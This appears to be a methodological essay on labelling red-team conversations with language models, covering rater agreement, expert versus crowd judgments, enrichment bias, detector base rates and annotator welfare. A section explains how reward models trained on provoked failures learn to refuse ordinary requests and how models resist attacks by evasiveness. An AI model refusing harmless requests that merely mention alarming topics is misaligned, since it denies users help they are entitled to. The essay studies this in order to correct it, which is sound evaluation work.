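Three reviewers later rated 1,000 of the conversations. Among the reviewers and the original attacker, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If about 35% of attacks count as successes, as the attackers' own ratings suggest, a kappa of 0.49 means two people would agree on about 77% of conversations. Two people who each labelled a random 35% as successes would agree on 54.5%.

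Leaving out the attacker raised the best figure to 0.55. An attacker knows what they were hoping for and may judge a partial answer differently from someone who reads it without that expectation. Having another person label the result is safer, much as the FDA keeps truthers, who set the reference standard, separate from readers.

Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers how harmful and how actionable the responses were, but found no clear signal and didn't report the results. This is weak evidence against separate scales, because the researchers doubted that the workers had the expertise to judge instructions for making weapons or drugs. They suggested bringing in specialist organizations or letting workers flag conversations that need an expert. If workers flagged 5% of the collection and each case took ten minutes, specialists would need only about 325 hours. But workers may fail to recognize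 a technical danger, so the specialists should also check a random sample of unflagged conversations.

### Whose judgment of harm?

Experts in a company's policy can disagree with the public about what is safe. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 red-team conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

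The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they are better placed to judge whether a response breaks company policy, but the crowd's ratings are better evidence of what the public considers unsafe.

The crowd was less likely to say "unsafe", even though each rater answered 16 detailed safety questions and a single "yes" made their overall rating unsafe. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, would rate 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Combining many kinds of harm into one label can therefore magnify small errors.

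Agreement within demographic groups also varied, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, and white raters did by two measures of how concentrated a group's answers were. Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics influenced perceptions of safety more than others, so it is risky to assume that any mixed panel will capture the relevant differences.

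*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) matched annotators to the type of harm they judged. In this Google DeepMind study, 225 people produced 8,360 red-team conversations and 286 people labelled them. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged conversations about public affairs, and members of the targeted group usually judged conversations involving hate speech and stereotypes. For comparison, people outside the group also judged some of those conversations.

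| Rule | Rated as broken by members of the group | Rated as broken by others |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Only 17% of these conversations had ratings from both group members and outsiders, so most of the comparison is between ratings of different conversations. Having both rate the same conversations would give a cleaner estimate.

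The higher figure doesn't show that group members were more accurate, because no independent test exists for hate speech. They may have knowledge that helps them recognize coded insults outsiders miss. They may also have a stronger claim to decide what demeans them, which is closer to Coyne's authority model. Either reason justifies recruiting them, but two people can't represent a whole group.

### Arbitration and written criteria

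In Weidinger and colleagues' project, two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their choices. If their ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read both explanations and added a third rating. The dataset includes all three. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced it to broken or not broken.

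The arbitration trigger can miss cases where two annotators give opposite verdicts, because "probably not broken" and "probably broken" are only one point apart. A developer who needs a yes-or-no label should send every such disagreement to arbitration.

The explanations showed that some annotators disagreed about the rule itself, such as whether a fictional story can count as promoting a stereotype, or whether a model is at fault when the user pressed it into a harmful answer. Different arbitrators may answer such questions differently, whereas the policy's owner could settle each one for every affected conversation, as with the lock-picking request. Policy owners are therefore well suited to arbitrate the policy label, but they have no special authority over how much an insult hurts or whether a chemical recipe works.

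Specific criteria may also prevent disputes. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of AI agents that operate computers, and gives each case its own safety criterion. Two annotators working independently agreed on 210 of 216 attempts. Agreement was much higher than on Anthropic's broad question about success, but the comparison is loose because both annotators worked on the project and the figure isn't corrected for chance.

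*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, labels severity separately from other features of a response. It compared GPT-4o's labels with majority votes from a pool of 35 people. Kappa was 0.901 for the severity of the test cases and 0.853 for the harmfulness of responses. For responses, the researchers first converted GPT-4o's 0–10 scores into rankings. This avoids penalizing GPT-4o for being generally strict or lenient, but it can't show whether GPT-4o and the people would set the same threshold for unacceptable harm. Both kappas measure GPT-4o's agreement with the majority, not how well individual people agreed with each other.

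Labelling some harms requires clinical knowledge. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, used three raters and a majority vote to label responses for training its automatic evaluator. In a separate exploratory study, a Stanford psychiatry group labelled responses about suicide and self-harm, looking for faults that ordinary annotators may miss. Its method accounts for how much suicidal thinking the user's message reveals. Specialists won't always agree, as Jafari and colleagues found with three psychiatrists, so a project should keep each specialist's severity rating even when its policy label needs a single answer.

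*AILuminate* also reports that its own process needs clearer guidelines, more meetings with annotators and more ratings per response. An international team wrote its standard in American English and in line with US cultural norms, without a public comment period. A company using such labels outside the US should have local annotators rate a sample. The people who build these datasets can also have similar backgrounds. All 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had trained in computer science. That training helps them judge code, but it doesn't help them judge a drug dose or an insult.

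### Enrichment, stress testing and context bias

Medical researchers also collect a higher proportion of abnormal cases than they would see in a clinic. The FDA calls this enrichment, and permits it because a study of a rare disease might otherwise need a very large number of patients. In stress testing, researchers add unusually difficult cases that still fall within the device's intended use. This can exaggerate the device's benefit if it helps most with difficult cases.

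A red-teamer usually watches how a particular model responds and keeps trying until it fails. The FDA advises against choosing test cases for an imaging device by how the device performs on them. Developers want red-teamers to choose cases this way because it finds faults, but the share of attacks that succeed then depends on the attackers' skill and patience, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

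The topics differ as well. Weidinger and colleagues compared several red-team collections, including their own, with real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but about 1% of the team's own collection. Another 13% of the flagged conversations concerned software or image analysis, which the team's collection didn't cover at all. Their red-teamers couldn't upload documents, which explains part of the gap.

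Attackers also change their behaviour after a developer fixes a fault. *AILuminate* warns that an expert adapting to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses than the benchmark's fixed prompts do. Old labels can stay correct while the collection becomes a poor sample of current attacks, so developers need to collect new conversations regularly.

Enrichment can affect labellers too. Context bias occurs when readers change how they judge cases because abnormal ones are much more common in the study than in practice. This bias may help explain why the six radiologists described earlier missed more cancers in their daily work than in a test set where half the cases were cancers.

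Annotators who know that every conversation came from an attack might likewise see harm in an ambiguous reply. After reading a hundred hateful responses, they might instead accept a mild insult. A developer could measure the effect by placing the same 200 conversations in two batches, one mostly harmful and one mostly harmless, and randomly assigning annotators to one or the other. If the labels on the shared conversations differed, the developer should add enough ordinary conversations to match the intended use more closely. Annotators would still need a warning that harmful material may appear.

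### When one conversation in a thousand is harmful

Suppose a harm detector catches 95% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common harmful conversations are. The table shows the results for 100,000 conversations.

| Harmful conversations | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
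|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. In ordinary use, more than 98% of the conversations it blocked would be harmless, even though its results on a balanced red-team test would seem to justify blocking users automatically. The FDA warns that enriched studies bias predictive values in this way, and says that correcting the bias requires an estimate of prevalence from outside the study.

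If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a detector needs a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. A developer could be reasonably confident of that specificity if the detector raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless conversations. These should include ordinary conversations, such as a parent asking which garden plants are poisonous, as well as failed attacks, because the two may look very different.

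False alarms can also distort comparisons between models. *AILuminate* uses an evaluator designed to miss few unsafe responses, even though it raises many false alarms. The benchmark gives most grades by dividing a model's rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference system. The paper expects false alarms to affect these grades much less because both rates have the same bias.

However, the bias doesn't cancel in a ratio. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are unsafe, compared with 0.5% for the reference. The ratio is 4 and the grade is "Poor". If the evaluator catches every unsafe response but also flags 5% of safe ones, the measured rates are 6.9% and 5.5%. The ratio falls to about 1.3, and the grade rises to "Good". The evaluator's real false-alarm rate may be different, but when harms are rare, even a low rate can distort the ratio.

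### Learning to refuse too much

A reward model that learns mostly from provoked failures may also learn to reward unnecessary refusals. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which users mention poison, and the refusal wins 950 of them because most of these users wanted to hurt someone. A reward model that detects only the topic will learn to score refusals about 2.9 higher, the natural logarithm of the 19-to-1 odds. A language model trained with it would learn to refuse everyone who mentions poison, although perhaps 99 in 100 ordinary users who do so want to protect a child or a dog.

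To solve this, the reward model needs pairs with similar wording but different purposes, so that labellers prefer a refusal when the user wants to poison someone and an answer when the user wants to keep a dog safe. Adding ordinary questions in their natural proportion wouldn't be enough. If the model still distinguished questions only by subject, it would now favour answering everyone, including the one user in 100 with a harmful purpose.

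Labellers also need a way to mark a refusal as the worse response. Anthropic's red-teamers chose the more harmful response, so an evasive answer could almost always be labelled the better one. Ganguli and colleagues found that models were hardest to provoke when another model picked the least harmful of 16 candidate responses, but these models seemed to resist by being evasive. Anthropic's researchers therefore collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and trained the reward model on both kinds. They report that this eased the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without making the reward model less accurate about harmlessness.

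For the same reason, tests need cases with no attack. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's safe-response rate before and after an attack, using the same evaluator, and reports the difference. The test before the attack comes from MLCommons and uses 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard.

Subtracting the rates handles evaluator errors better than dividing them. Suppose the true safe rates are 98% before the attack and 80% after it, and the evaluator gets 5% of both safe and unsafe responses wrong. It will measure 93.2% and 77%, a difference of 16.2 points instead of 18. This holds only if the evaluator's error rates stay the same under attack. MLCommons says those rates aren't yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

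These control prompts are still about hazardous subjects. A model that refused everything would have a safe rate of 100% both before and after the attack, so its difference would be a perfect zero. A developer also needs harmless requests, with annotators labelling whether each refusal was justified. Including some that sound dangerous would show whether the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words.

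### Protecting the people who read it

Reading abuse and threats for hours can distress annotators, and safety practices borrowed from radiology don't address this. Before designing their project, Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who had worked with content reviewers. The researchers warned participants about the material, encouraged breaks, and let attackers choose subjects they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff.

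The researchers paid reviewers by the hour, at a rate of at least $20, because strict quotas can add to the stress. Hourly pay may also protect quality. Most of the attackers worked on a platform that paid for each set of five conversations, and some of them repeated the same simple template to finish faster.

In a survey, reviewers rated how upset they felt on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31, and several said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional, and its 49 replies came from only 15 people. The same average could result from slight discomfort in a third of the replies or severe distress in about four. Sporadic replies also couldn't show the effects of months of exposure. A larger project should track each reviewer's scores over time and contact people who leave.

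Letting annotators skip disturbing conversations is humane, but if they skip the worst ones, the dataset will understate how severe the failures were. The FDA uses the term verification bias for a similar problem, in which a study leaves out patients whose true condition nobody established. A developer can record each skip and offer the conversation to another annotator who has agreed to read such material. If nobody wants to read it, the developer should record the label as missing rather than count the response as safe.

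Automatic evaluators can reduce the amount of text annotators read, but not necessarily the amount of harmful text. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, so the human annotator could have read only the other 112. Those 112, about a tenth of the total, included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator considered successful attacks.

Matching annotators to the targeted group concentrates the burden further, because the people best able to recognize an insult must read the most insults about their own group. A developer could assign matched annotators only a random sample and the cases on which other annotators disagree. The sample would show how often annotators outside the group miss an insult, and therefore whether group members need to read the rest.
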